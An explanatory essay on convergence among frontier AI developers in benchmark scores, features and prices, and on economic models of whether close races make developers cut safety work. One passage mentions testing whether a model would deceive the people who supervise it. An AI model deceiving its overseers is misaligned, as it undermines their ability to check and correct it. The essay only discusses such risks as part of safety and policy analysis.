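# Convergence among frontier AI developers on benchmarks, features and prices, and its effect on the race between them

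## What convergence means and how it is measured

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Since 2023, these companies' models have moved closer together in public test scores, their products have come to look alike, and the companies have cut prices in response to one another. Convergence is this narrowing of the differences between developers in capability, features or price. Parity means that the remaining difference is too small to matter for a given purpose. The purpose has to be stated because two models can be at parity for drafting emails but far apart for finding flaws in software.

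### The companies and how they earn money

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic makes Claude. Google makes Gemini, and unlike those two it also owns a search engine, a large advertising business and a cloud computing service. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, used to release its Llama models as open weights, meaning anyone could download and run them. But the research group Epoch AI lists Meta's 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through Meta's own interface.

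Elon Musk's AI company, which makes Grok, was called xAI until July 2026. It then became SpaceXAI, five months after its merger with the rocket company SpaceX (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October, Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift toward the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). It appears as xAI in older sources.

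The main Chinese competitors are DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, publish their models' weights. Alibaba, an online retailer with a cloud business, publishes the weights of some Qwen models and sells others, such as Qwen3-Max, only as a service.

Most of these companies sell the same things in the same ways. Consumers pay a monthly subscription for a chat assistant. Software developers and businesses pay for each token, a piece of text about the size of a short word, that a model reads or writes. InterCapital describes these pay-per-token sales as Anthropic's largest channel, with no minimum commitment. Cloud companies also resell models to their own customers. Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing shows revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, from metered usage and subscriptions and none from advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's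 IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Developers who give their weights away can still charge for running the model, though anyone else with enough chips can offer the same model for less.

The rivals also supply one another. Google and Amazon hold stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use a data center, and Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month, according to 杨 (2026), in *xAI 正式更名为 SpaceXAI，全新 logo 同步上路*. Through such stakes and contracts, a company can profit from a rival's success even if its own models fall behind.

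### Capability, features and price

Capability, features and price can each converge without the others. Suppose two developers have models that do equally well on every test. One sells a plain chat window, while the other sells a coding agent, a browser and a memory of past conversations, and charges three times as much. They have converged on capability but not on features or price. A third company could match the second's features and prices with a much weaker model.

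Features are easy to compare, since anyone can open both products. Prices also look easy to compare, since developers quote them per million tokens. They charge separately for input (what the customer sends), output (what the model writes) and cached input (text the model has already processed in the session), which has a lower rate than new input. The cached rate matters a lot for agents, because an agent on a long task rereads the same files and instructions at almost every step.

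Suppose a model costs $5 per million tokens of input, $25 for output and $0.50 for cached input. A coding task in which it reads 200,000 new tokens, rereads 1.8 million cached ones and writes 40,000 costs $1.00 plus $0.90 plus $1.00, or $2.90. A rival charges half as much for every type of token, but its model uses three times as many tokens on the same task, so the task costs $4.35. If the rival's model also fails one attempt in four while the first model always succeeds, and the customer has to pay for the failures, each finished task costs $5.80, twice as much as with the first model. Cost per task, which counts all tokens and all failed attempts, is therefore a better measure of price convergence than token prices, but it is much harder to look up.

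### Arena scores

Capability is even harder to compare. One widely quoted measure is based on people's votes. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced a website where a visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site, which is now a company called Arena, shows the models' names only after the vote. Votes cast with the names visible do not count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

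The obvious way to rank the models would be by the share of votes each one wins. As *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out, that would mislead when models face opponents of different strength. Arena's founders began with the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game. But a chess player improves or declines, while most models stay fixed once released. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the group that then ran the site, announced a change to the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that fits all the votes at once and ignores their order. On the resulting scale, a model that leads another by d points should win this share of the votes between them:

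P = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

If two models have the same score, the formula gives each an expected win rate of 50%, counting a tie as half a win. A 100-point lead raises the higher-scoring model's rate to 64%, and a 400-point lead gives it odds of ten to one. Only the difference between the scores affects the result. The choice of 400, and the 1,000 points that Arena normally adds to each score, just put the numbers in the range familiar from chess.

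Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found the four leading companies within 25 points of one another in March 2026. For a 25-point gap, 10^(−25/400) is 0.866 and 1/1.866 is 0.536, so the higher model's expected score is about 54%, counting each tie as half a win. Ties are common. In an older Arena log, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, counted them in 35% of votes between unrelated models. At that rate, the higher model would win 36 votes in a hundred, lose 29 and tie the rest.

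Bakshi and colleagues used 1.8 million votes to test whether a single score per model can predict head-to-head results. For unrelated models, results against shared opponents predicted those between them almost perfectly, so the scores are reliable for comparing rival companies. They were less accurate within families. Votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted, probably because near-copies differ in only a few details and voters judge them on those.

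Voters like long and heavily formatted answers, so Arena by default adjusts its scores for length and formatting. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same method on a smaller scale to compare models that AI agents had trained. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes, and the adjustment cut the top model's lead over the next from 21 points to one. The experiment had only 795 votes, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the correction was about as large as the whole spread between the four leading companies, so it is hard to conclude much from which of them ranks first.

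Models that are close together on a general ranking can still differ widely on particular kinds of work. *DSArena* (2026), a ranking of AI agents that analyze data, puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 133 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which corresponds to odds of about 2.15 to one in Opus 5's favor.

### Composite indices and saturation

The alternative to votes is a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks. A single benchmark is of limited use for tracking convergence because developers do not all run their models on the same ones, and good models eventually get nearly everything right.

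A composite capability index gets around both by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses 41 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out in full, resembles one that school examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. (Google DeepMind, itself a competitor, funded that paper and contributed researchers, though Epoch AI has full rights over the index.) Each model gets a capability C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

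score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's software fits C, D and α for all models and benchmarks at once, choosing the values that best match the recorded scores. No benchmark has to be run on every model, because if one model was tested on A and B and another on B and C, their scores on B link the two. Epoch AI fixes the scale's units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

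A benchmark's slope determines how large a given difference in capability looks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles). Between index scores of 140 and 150, the expected result rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same two models would look 20 percentage points apart on WeirdML and 47 apart on ARC-AGI, so a raw gap on a single benchmark is hard to interpret without knowing which benchmark it is.

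If the two models are instead at 170 and 180 on the scale, the gap between them is still ten index points, but the formula puts their ARC-AGI scores at 99.4% and 99.9%, which is an example of saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its top models have become statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the highest level the test seems to allow. They call it stagnation when the top models bunch together well below that level, and better models may later end it. They found saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks, with higher rates among the older ones.

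Suppose two models score 95% and 93% on a test of 1,000 questions. The margin of error on the difference, at the usual 95% confidence level, is about 2.1 percentage points, so chance alone could account for the gap.

Benchmark saturation can be mistaken for convergence, because scores on an old test cluster near the top whether or not the models have become more alike. Epoch AI guards against this by including a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, where differences still show.

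### Score gaps and lead times

Lead time is the number of months a follower takes to match a level the leader has reached. When progress is fast, the score gap is a very misleading guide to lead time, because a large gap can correspond to a short delay. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 index points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, with several OpenAI releases in between. Yet the average delay was only four months.

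Lead time is roughly the gap in points divided by the rate at which the leaders' scores rise. If the leaders gain two points a month, a follower who is 8 points behind is where they were four months ago. If they gain half a point a month, the same gap amounts to sixteen months. Faster progress therefore shortens the lead in months even when the gap in points stays the same, and when progress is slow, a tiny gap can take a year to close.

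The division is only rough because scores rise in jumps. OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, about half the pace that Epoch AI's averages would suggest. Comparing release dates is safer. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with an index score of 151.6, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5. GPT-5.5 came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and scored 158.2. The 6.6-point gap would have mattered to a customer choosing between those two models in April, but OpenAI had more reason to care about the lag in months when deciding how long it could spend testing its next model.

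### Speed, safety and the race

Convergence affects safety through race dynamics, the way each developer's choice of speed and caution depends on what its rivals do. Safety work takes time, staff and computing power that could otherwise go into the next model. Suppose a developer wants two more months to check whether a model would help someone build a weapon or would deceive the people who supervise it. If its nearest rival is a year behind, the developer loses two months of sales by waiting, but if the rival is one month behind, it loses its lead as well.

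Developers can also pace themselves, which means deliberately holding capability progress to a rate that safety work can match. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's listing documents to mean that the company won't do this alone and wants any pacing to cover the whole industry. He also finds in them the claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. On this reading, what Anthropic does about safety depends heavily on how close its rivals are and what they are willing to do.

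People draw four conclusions from this. Some expect close rivals to cut safety work, because any delay can now lose a developer its lead. Others expect the race to weaken, because being first is worth less when competitors soon sell something just as good for less money. Others think evenly matched developers are well placed to slow down together, since none of them would be giving up a large advantage. And some hold that parity on public tests matters little, because the important leads are in models and research that developers keep to themselves.

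## The view that close rivals cut safety to stay ahead

Philosophers and economists have built mathematical models of the argument that a developer with close rivals risks falling behind if it is careful. In some models the danger comes from a small lead, and in others it comes from the number of competitors or the value of winning. The difference matters because convergence shrinks leads without necessarily changing the other two factors.

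### How a small lead limits safety

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

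A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The number e, which Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader's exceeds the runner-up's by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can accept defeat. It then gets (1 − e)s on average, because the leader's AI works with probability s. Or it can overtake, but for that it has to cut its own safety to just below s − D. It would win, but its AI would work only with probability s − D, so that is also its expected payoff. It therefore holds back as long as

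s − D ≤ (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses

s = min(1, D/e)

When e = 1, the runner-up gets nothing from the leader's success, so it is willing to drop all its precautions, and the leader can keep only as much safety as its lead allows. With a lead of D = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the probability of disaster is 50%. With a lead of D = 0.1, its safety is 0.1 and the probability is 90%. If complete safety would delay a model by ten months, these leads are five months and one month.

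In this example, the smaller lead alone raises the probability of disaster from 50% to 90%, without anyone becoming greedier or more reckless. The percentages themselves mean little, since they depend on the assumption that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. The model is useful for the link it draws between the size of the lead and the amount of safety the leader can keep.

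When all teams' capabilities are public, having more teams raises the risk of disaster, because the top two teams in a large group tend to be closer in capability than the top two in a small one. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and e = 1, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give an average disaster risk of 42% with two teams and 67% with five.

Knowledge of rivals' capabilities can also increase the risk. In the same two-team example, the risk falls from 42% to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to zero if it doesn't know even that. A team that knows no one's capability can't tell whether a small cut in safety would win it the race, but it knows the cut would make its own AI more dangerous. Public rankings such as Arena's move real developers closer to the case in which everyone knows everyone's capability, at least for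 released models.

That result about information depends on the assumption that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed it for two states racing to build a military technology. In their version a lead only raises the chance of winning, along the same kind of curve as Arena's formula for win rates:

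P = 1/(1 + exp(−m × k))

In this model, a state's chance of winning depends on its net lead, which is its lead minus what it gives up for safety, and on how decisive the race is. A net lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, and a 99% chance if it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. States cut safety drastically when they learn they are close, and compete less when they learn they are far apart. On balance, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive.

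The race for the atomic bomb shows how ignorance of a rival's progress can do harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the American decision to continue, despite physicists' safety worries, partly to uncertainty about how close Germany was. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. Publishing benchmark scores could therefore reduce the danger between developers who wrongly believe they are close, but it would probably increase the danger between those who really are.

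A close race can be safer than one in which a capable rival is slightly behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the rivalry is moderate or the follower is weak, the follower waits, and the shared risk rises if it catches up. But if the rivalry is bitter and the follower is within reach of winning, it deploys early, and catching up reduces the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also found that people who fell behind in a laboratory race game took the unsafe option more often. The effect of convergence on the danger therefore depends on where the follower started and how badly it wants to win.

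### Rivals with similar technology

Developers can also converge in their methods, so that their models tend to be safe or unsafe together. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, studied two firms that can each release a model immediately or test it first and decide later. A firm that releases early keeps a larger share of the market when its rival follows. A firm can withdraw a model that turns out to be unsafe.

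Releasing early pays off most when both models are safe, because the rival would then enter the market and split it. If each model has an 80% chance of being safe, both are safe 64% of the time when the two chances are independent, and 80% of the time when the models are so alike that they share every flaw. Similarity therefore strengthens the incentive to release first, even if both firms would earn more by testing.

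When a firm's own tests reveal little, similar technology can instead lead firms to delay release. Each can learn about the safety of its own model from the release of a rival's, so both may hold back in the hope that the other goes first. Choi and colleagues find that this waiting tends to replace the race as the probability of an unsafe model rises, until the risk is so high that neither firm would release early in any case. So similar technology makes hasty release more likely mainly when tests are informative, the first firm to release gets a large advantage and the danger is moderate.

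### More firms competing for the same resources

Even if the leader's margin stays the same, convergence can bring more developers within reach of winning. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of firms affects a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of intellectual work at or above the human level. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe but slows the firm down. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they devote more of it to speed and less to safety.

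It isn't obvious that more rivals should lead a firm to cut safety, because each firm then has less influence on who wins and so less reason to hurry. But more rivals also reduce the penalty for cutting safety. In an earlier version of the model, *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026) points out that a firm's own carelessness matters only if that firm wins, which is less likely when it has more rivals.

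As the number of firms grows, the penalty for going faster can shrink more than the gain. Suppose a firm's chance of arriving first equals its share of the industry's total speed. If there are two equal firms and one goes 1% faster, its chance rises by 0.25 percentage points. With ten firms, the same effort adds only 0.09 points, about a third as much. But the extra danger matters only if the firm arrives first, which happens in about one race in ten instead of one in two, so the danger counts a fifth as much.

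In the model, a firm that achieves AGI can also expect to gain from it if the market is below a critical size, even allowing for the possibility of catastrophe. Above that size the expected value is negative, but firms race anyway because a firm that dropped out would lose its chance of the prize and still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe. Dziuda gives this explanation in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. It may also explain why some heads of AI companies ask for regulation while spending billions on the race.

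Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. If that number is below a critical level, extra resources can make a catastrophe less likely when AGI arrives, because firms spend some of them on safety. With more firms, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. A limit on chips could therefore increase the risk of catastrophe in an industry with only a few developers.

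A new competitor often brings its own investors and chips, so the assumption of a fixed pool is easy to question. Gan's model, published in November 2026, does not make that assumption.

### The prize and the hazard externality

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons for racing and estimates the size of each in a scenario. The scenario covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three equal developers each decide what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the value of all three.

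In Gan's model, more capable models are more dangerous, but safety knowledge grows with time and reduces the danger. Slower development gives that knowledge more time to grow before the most capable models arrive. It also prolongs exposure to the models already in use, but at the speeds Gan compares, the extra knowledge outweighs that. The total danger over the whole period is H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). Lowering H by 0.01 raises the chance of survival by about 1%.

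A developer that finishes a month earlier gets its profits sooner, which Gan values at 0.25%, and improves its odds of winning a commercial prize that makes up half of the industry's value. A year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. When all three developers are level, the better odds from one extra month are worth about 2.5% of what each expects to earn, which brings the total gain to 2.75%.

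The extra speed also adds danger, but the developer counts only a third of that harm, because its two rivals each have just as much to lose. Gan calls this the hazard externality, where an externality is a harm that falls on others. So the developer slows down only if a month's delay would lower H by three times 2.75%, or about 0.083.

If a common rule sets one research share for all three developers, one of them wins the prize however fast they go, so the only gain from speed is the 0.25%. The calculation also includes everyone's losses. A month's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers H by 0.0025, about one thirty-third of the reduction a racing developer would require.

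| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all developers | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
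| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing, head start half as decisive | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |

The probability under a common rule, rounded to 6% above, is 5.8%. It would fall to 4.1% if every developer also had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety research. Without a common rule, the same requirement would leave the probability at 53.6%, because racing developers would respond to the lower danger by speeding up. They would put all their remaining computing power into capability research and leave none for customers.

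The prize's share of the danger depends on which force is removed first. If speed no longer affects who wins the prize, the probability falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the common rule. If developers first count all the danger they create, the probability falls to 33%, and ending the contest then closes only 39% of the original gap. The prize's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times the weight to every gain from speed, including its better odds of winning the prize.

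Adding developers strengthens both forces. Each newcomer is another rival to take the prize from, and its arrival means every developer counts a smaller fraction of the danger. Four racing developers would reach the limit of 95%, leaving 5% for safety. Each brings its own computing power, whereas the firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool. If each newcomer also adds its own danger, individual developers may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan tried, from one developer to five.

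One developer's restraint achieves little because the other two keep competing and creating danger. If it slows to the 0.06% set by the common rule, its rivals cut their share only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the improvement the common rule would bring. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from the other model, in which a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down in response to a small step toward caution only if the prize is large compared with what developers keep regardless of who wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

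Immediate publication of every capability finding would slow all the developers to the pace of the common rule. Faster research would not improve anyone's odds of winning the prize, because rivals would have each advance on the same day. The hazard externality would also disappear. Each developer's research would advance the whole industry, raising everyone's danger in the same proportion as it brought profits forward, so its choice would match the industry's. Actual open releases fall well short of this, because they come after a delay during which the publisher keeps its lead, and because companies hold some research back. Foreign rivals could also use the findings, a complication that Gan leaves out.

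All these numbers depend on scenario assumptions. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest so that they would choose to spend that much. The model therefore shows what would follow if developers raced this hard, but not that they do. With a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, the prize's average share of the gap drops from 65% to 44%. If that probability were below about 12%, impatience for profits and the hazard externality would lead developers to spend more than half their computing power on capability research even without a contest.

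Gan's model also keeps the developers level throughout, so it doesn't directly show what happens when a gap closes. Its payoff formula suggests that, with these inputs, closing a gap changes very little. A developer gains about 2.5% from an extra month when all three are level, and about 2.1% when it is a year ahead of or a year behind the other two. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, the slightest lead decides the race. Gan's results are better evidence that competition among several developers for a large prize is dangerous than that convergence increases the danger.

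### Whether safety costs speed

All of these models assume that safety slows a developer down or uses resources that could have gone into speed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states plainly that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier.

However, customers want models that work properly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which is mostly about what could go wrong, accepts that competition need not reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. A coding agent that deletes the wrong files will lose customers, so preventing such mistakes may help a developer win.

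This reply works well for faults that customers notice, but less well for the precautions that matter most in these models. A customer can't easily tell whether a developer spent two months checking that a model wouldn't help someone build a weapon, and most of the weapon's victims would be people other than the customer. The argument that close rivals cut safety requires only that some important safety work takes time without bringing in much revenue, which seems likely.

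The risk also depends on how much each precaution slows development. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each added unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount. If the most useful precautions slow development only a little and only the last few slow it a lot, a developer with a small lead could add a lot of safety and still stay ahead. The danger would still grow as the lead shrank, but a lead of 0.1 would no longer mean a 90% risk.

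### Whether the first developer takes the prize

The race is worth running only if the winner gets much more than the others. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) assumes an extreme case in which the first to reach AGI gains lasting economic and military dominance and the runner-up gets almost nothing. Choi and colleagues give more ordinary reasons for an advantage. User data improves a model, better internal models speed up work on their successors, and customers find it hard to leave an assistant that has learned their habits. RAND, an American research institute, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that reinforces itself until rivals can no longer catch up.

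Others doubt that the prize is so large. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the gains from racing, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. Convergence strengthens this objection. If followers soon match each advance, losing the lead matters less, so e may fall along with the lead, D. If D falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and e falls from 1 to 0.2, the leader's safety, D/e, stays at 0.5.

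Developers could also reduce e on purpose. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the Armstrong model a promise by every firm to give away part of any enormous profit. If the winner gives half to causes that all the firms value as much as their own profits, this effectively halves e. A leader with a lead of 0.1 can then double its safety from 0.1 to 0.2.

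People who fear the race can reply that today's products are a poor guide to what the winner would gain. Rivals may copy one another's chat assistants within months, but the first developer to hand most of its research over to AI could still gain a permanent lead. Developers also act on what they expect to win, even if they are mistaken. And ending the contest wouldn't remove the hazard externality, which in Gan's scenario is enough by itself to keep the probability of catastrophe twice as high as it would be under a common rule.

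I find none of these replies

 conclusive. A breakaway of that kind would make the race dangerous whether or not current products were alike. To blame convergence, one has to show that developers are also close in the research that could lead to the breakaway.

### Whether a disaster harms everyone equally

In the Armstrong model, every team gets a payoff of 0 if there is a disaster, whichever team caused it. Bova and colleagues note that such a disaster need not mean extinction. A lesser disaster could also affect all developers alike if it led governments to ban the technology.

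Tan shows why a catastrophe that would harm both companies equally is a weak deterrent. Suppose a working AGI is worth 100 to the company that deploys it first, but whichever company does so, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which each loses 1,000. A company that deploys first can expect 80 − 200 = −120, while one whose rival deploys first can expect −200. Deploying first is better by 80, although both companies would be better off if neither deployed. If each would lose 10,000 instead, the figures are −1,920 and −2,000, and the difference is still 80. The size of the harm doesn't affect the choice because the expected harm is the same whichever company deploys first.

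The calculation assumes that the rival will deploy. If one company's restraint could persuade the other to wait, the catastrophe would no longer cancel out, and a larger catastrophe would be a stronger reason to hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for instance, considers two firms that can adjust their speed to each other's progress, and finds that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. Tan replies that such restraint may be possible before a race begins, but that once a race is underway, each company has to expect the other to speed up.

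Many accidents would also hurt the company responsible more than its rivals. It would face lawsuits, lose customers to competitors and perhaps have to withdraw its model. That gives a developer a selfish reason for caution, and Tan finds that liability can remove the incentive to deploy at a loss if it equals the harm to both players combined. No company could pay that much after a catastrophe, and there might be no court left to make it pay. Tan argues that liability would still deter developers, because they can't know whether a failure would be small enough for them to survive and be sued. But this works only if they expect courts to hold them responsible for the smaller failures.

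## The view that cheap, interchangeable models weaken the race

A commodity is a product, such as wheat or electricity, that buyers choose mainly on price because every supplier's version is about equally good. If AI models are becoming commodities, close competition could make the race less dangerous. Rivals would soon match any advance, so the leader couldn't charge more for long and investors would place less value on being first. Developers would then have to compete on cost, reliability and trust, which would favor careful developers.

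Few people defend every step of that argument. Economists and industry analysts argue that developers will earn little profit from their models, but they usually draw no conclusion about safety. The claim that the market rewards care comes mainly from executives at Anthropic, who have a commercial interest in making it.

### Why a copied model earns little

Narayanan and Kapur make the fullest case about profits in *Up the Stack*. Their essay is part of a project that treats AI as a normal technology, one that will follow the economic patterns of earlier inventions such as railroads. They observe that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google "produce models that behave and perform similarly to each other", and that the main methods of improving models have advanced in "near-lockstep". Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, told Patel in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI* that a model company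 may suffer a "winner's curse" because its best work is "one copy away" from being commoditized. Microsoft would gain from this because it sells software that can run on other companies' models.

Suppose two developers have equally good models, and each can process a million tokens for $2. If one charges $10, the other can charge $9 and take all the customers. The first then drops to $8, and the cuts continue until the price is close to $2. At that point revenue covers the cost of running the chips but almost none of the cost of training the model. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox. Companies usually avoid it because their products differ or their customers can't easily leave. Narayanan and Kapur think AI models meet its conditions unusually well, because public benchmarks show customers how similar the models are and switching is easy.

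They also doubt that developers can make up for thin margins by selling more. The industry may invest $4–8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. It would need revenue of $16–32 trillion a year to recover that in five years at a net margin of 5%, which is higher than airlines usually earn. The upper figure is about a quarter of the world's current annual economic output.

Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, had already called models commodities in 2025, and argued that the leading developers' only lasting advantage was access to capital (Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI labs have no ‘moat’ except access to capital*, reports the talk). Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, objects to the assumption that better models will keep commanding higher prices. "But that is not how normal technology makes it to market," he told Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*

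Surveys by the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in OpenAI, are evidence against this view. a16z (2025) found that companies buy several models mainly because each is better at different work. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a later survey of 100 executives at large companies, in which 75% of Anthropic's customers were using its newest and most advanced models. Many buyers were therefore still paying for better performance.

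Narayanan and Kapur expect developers to escape thin margins by moving "up the stack", from selling tokens to selling finished products and AI agents that work inside a company. An agent that has learned how every team operates would be very hard to replace. But if customers are hard to win over later, developers have a reason to reach them early. Wang and colleagues already see switching costs rising, "reinforcing the advantage of early enterprise footholds". Cheap models could therefore turn a race for the best model into a race to sign up customers, which still rewards releasing products quickly.

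### Whether investors pay less for being first

OpenAI and Anthropic raised their money on the assumption that "owning the frontier will generate a massive return", according to Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*. In *Is AI Becoming a Commodity?*, written for a wealth management firm's clients, Capobianco (2026) sees early signs that this assumption may be wrong.

Anthropic's valuation doesn't yet show investors losing interest. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) put it at $183 billion in December 2025, about 18 times the annualized revenue the company expected to reach that month. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* later put it at $965 billion, about 15 times July's annualized revenue, and mentioned a reported plan to list at $2 trillion, or 31 times. So investors were paying roughly as much for each dollar of sales as before,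 even though rival models had become cheaper and better. They may have been paying more for fast growth than for being first, but the valuation doesn't show how much each contributed.

Some investors clearly value a technical lead. In June, PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, rated the durability of Anthropic's competitive advantage at 9 out of 10, citing Claude Opus 4.8's lead of 10.6 percentage points over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a coding benchmark. About two months later, DeepSeek released a model that came close to Opus 4.8 on coding tests, and priced its output at about 1% of what Opus 4.8's costs (Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero*). If that keeps happening, investors will find it hard to keep treating benchmark leads as durable.

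### Why evenly matched firms may innovate more

Lower profits would not necessarily slow developers down. A firm deciding whether to innovate compares what it would earn afterward with what it earns now. Competition makes innovation more attractive when it reduces the firm's current profits more than those it would earn after innovating. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, built a model around this comparison and tested it on British companies.

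Each industry in the model has two firms, which are either level or one step apart in technology. When one is ahead, it takes all the profit. When they are level, each earns a share of what a leader would earn. The share is half if they cooperate to keep prices up, and it falls to zero if they undercut each other until price equals cost.

Suppose a leader earns 100 a year and a laggard earns nothing. Firms that are level earn 50 each if competition is weak, but only 10 each if it is fierce. Pulling ahead of a level rival therefore adds 50 a year when competition is weak and 90 when it is fierce. Aghion and colleagues call this stronger incentive to pull ahead the escape-competition effect. But fierce competition weakens the laggard's incentive to catch up. The laggard can only hope to draw level, which would add 10 a year instead of 50, so it may give up.

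In the model, these two effects can produce an inverted U, in which innovation first rises with competition and then falls. When competition is weak, level firms feel little pressure to innovate and stay level for long periods, so more competition speeds up innovation. When competition is fierce, one firm soon gets ahead and the other has little reason to catch up. The industry then spends most of its time with one firm behind, and still more competition slows innovation.

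Aghion and colleagues found this pattern in data on 311 firms in 17 British industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Innovation peaked where profit margins, after deducting the cost of capital, were around 5% of sales. Innovation can also change how competitive an industry is, so they used policy changes such as privatizations to isolate the effect of competition, and found the same pattern.

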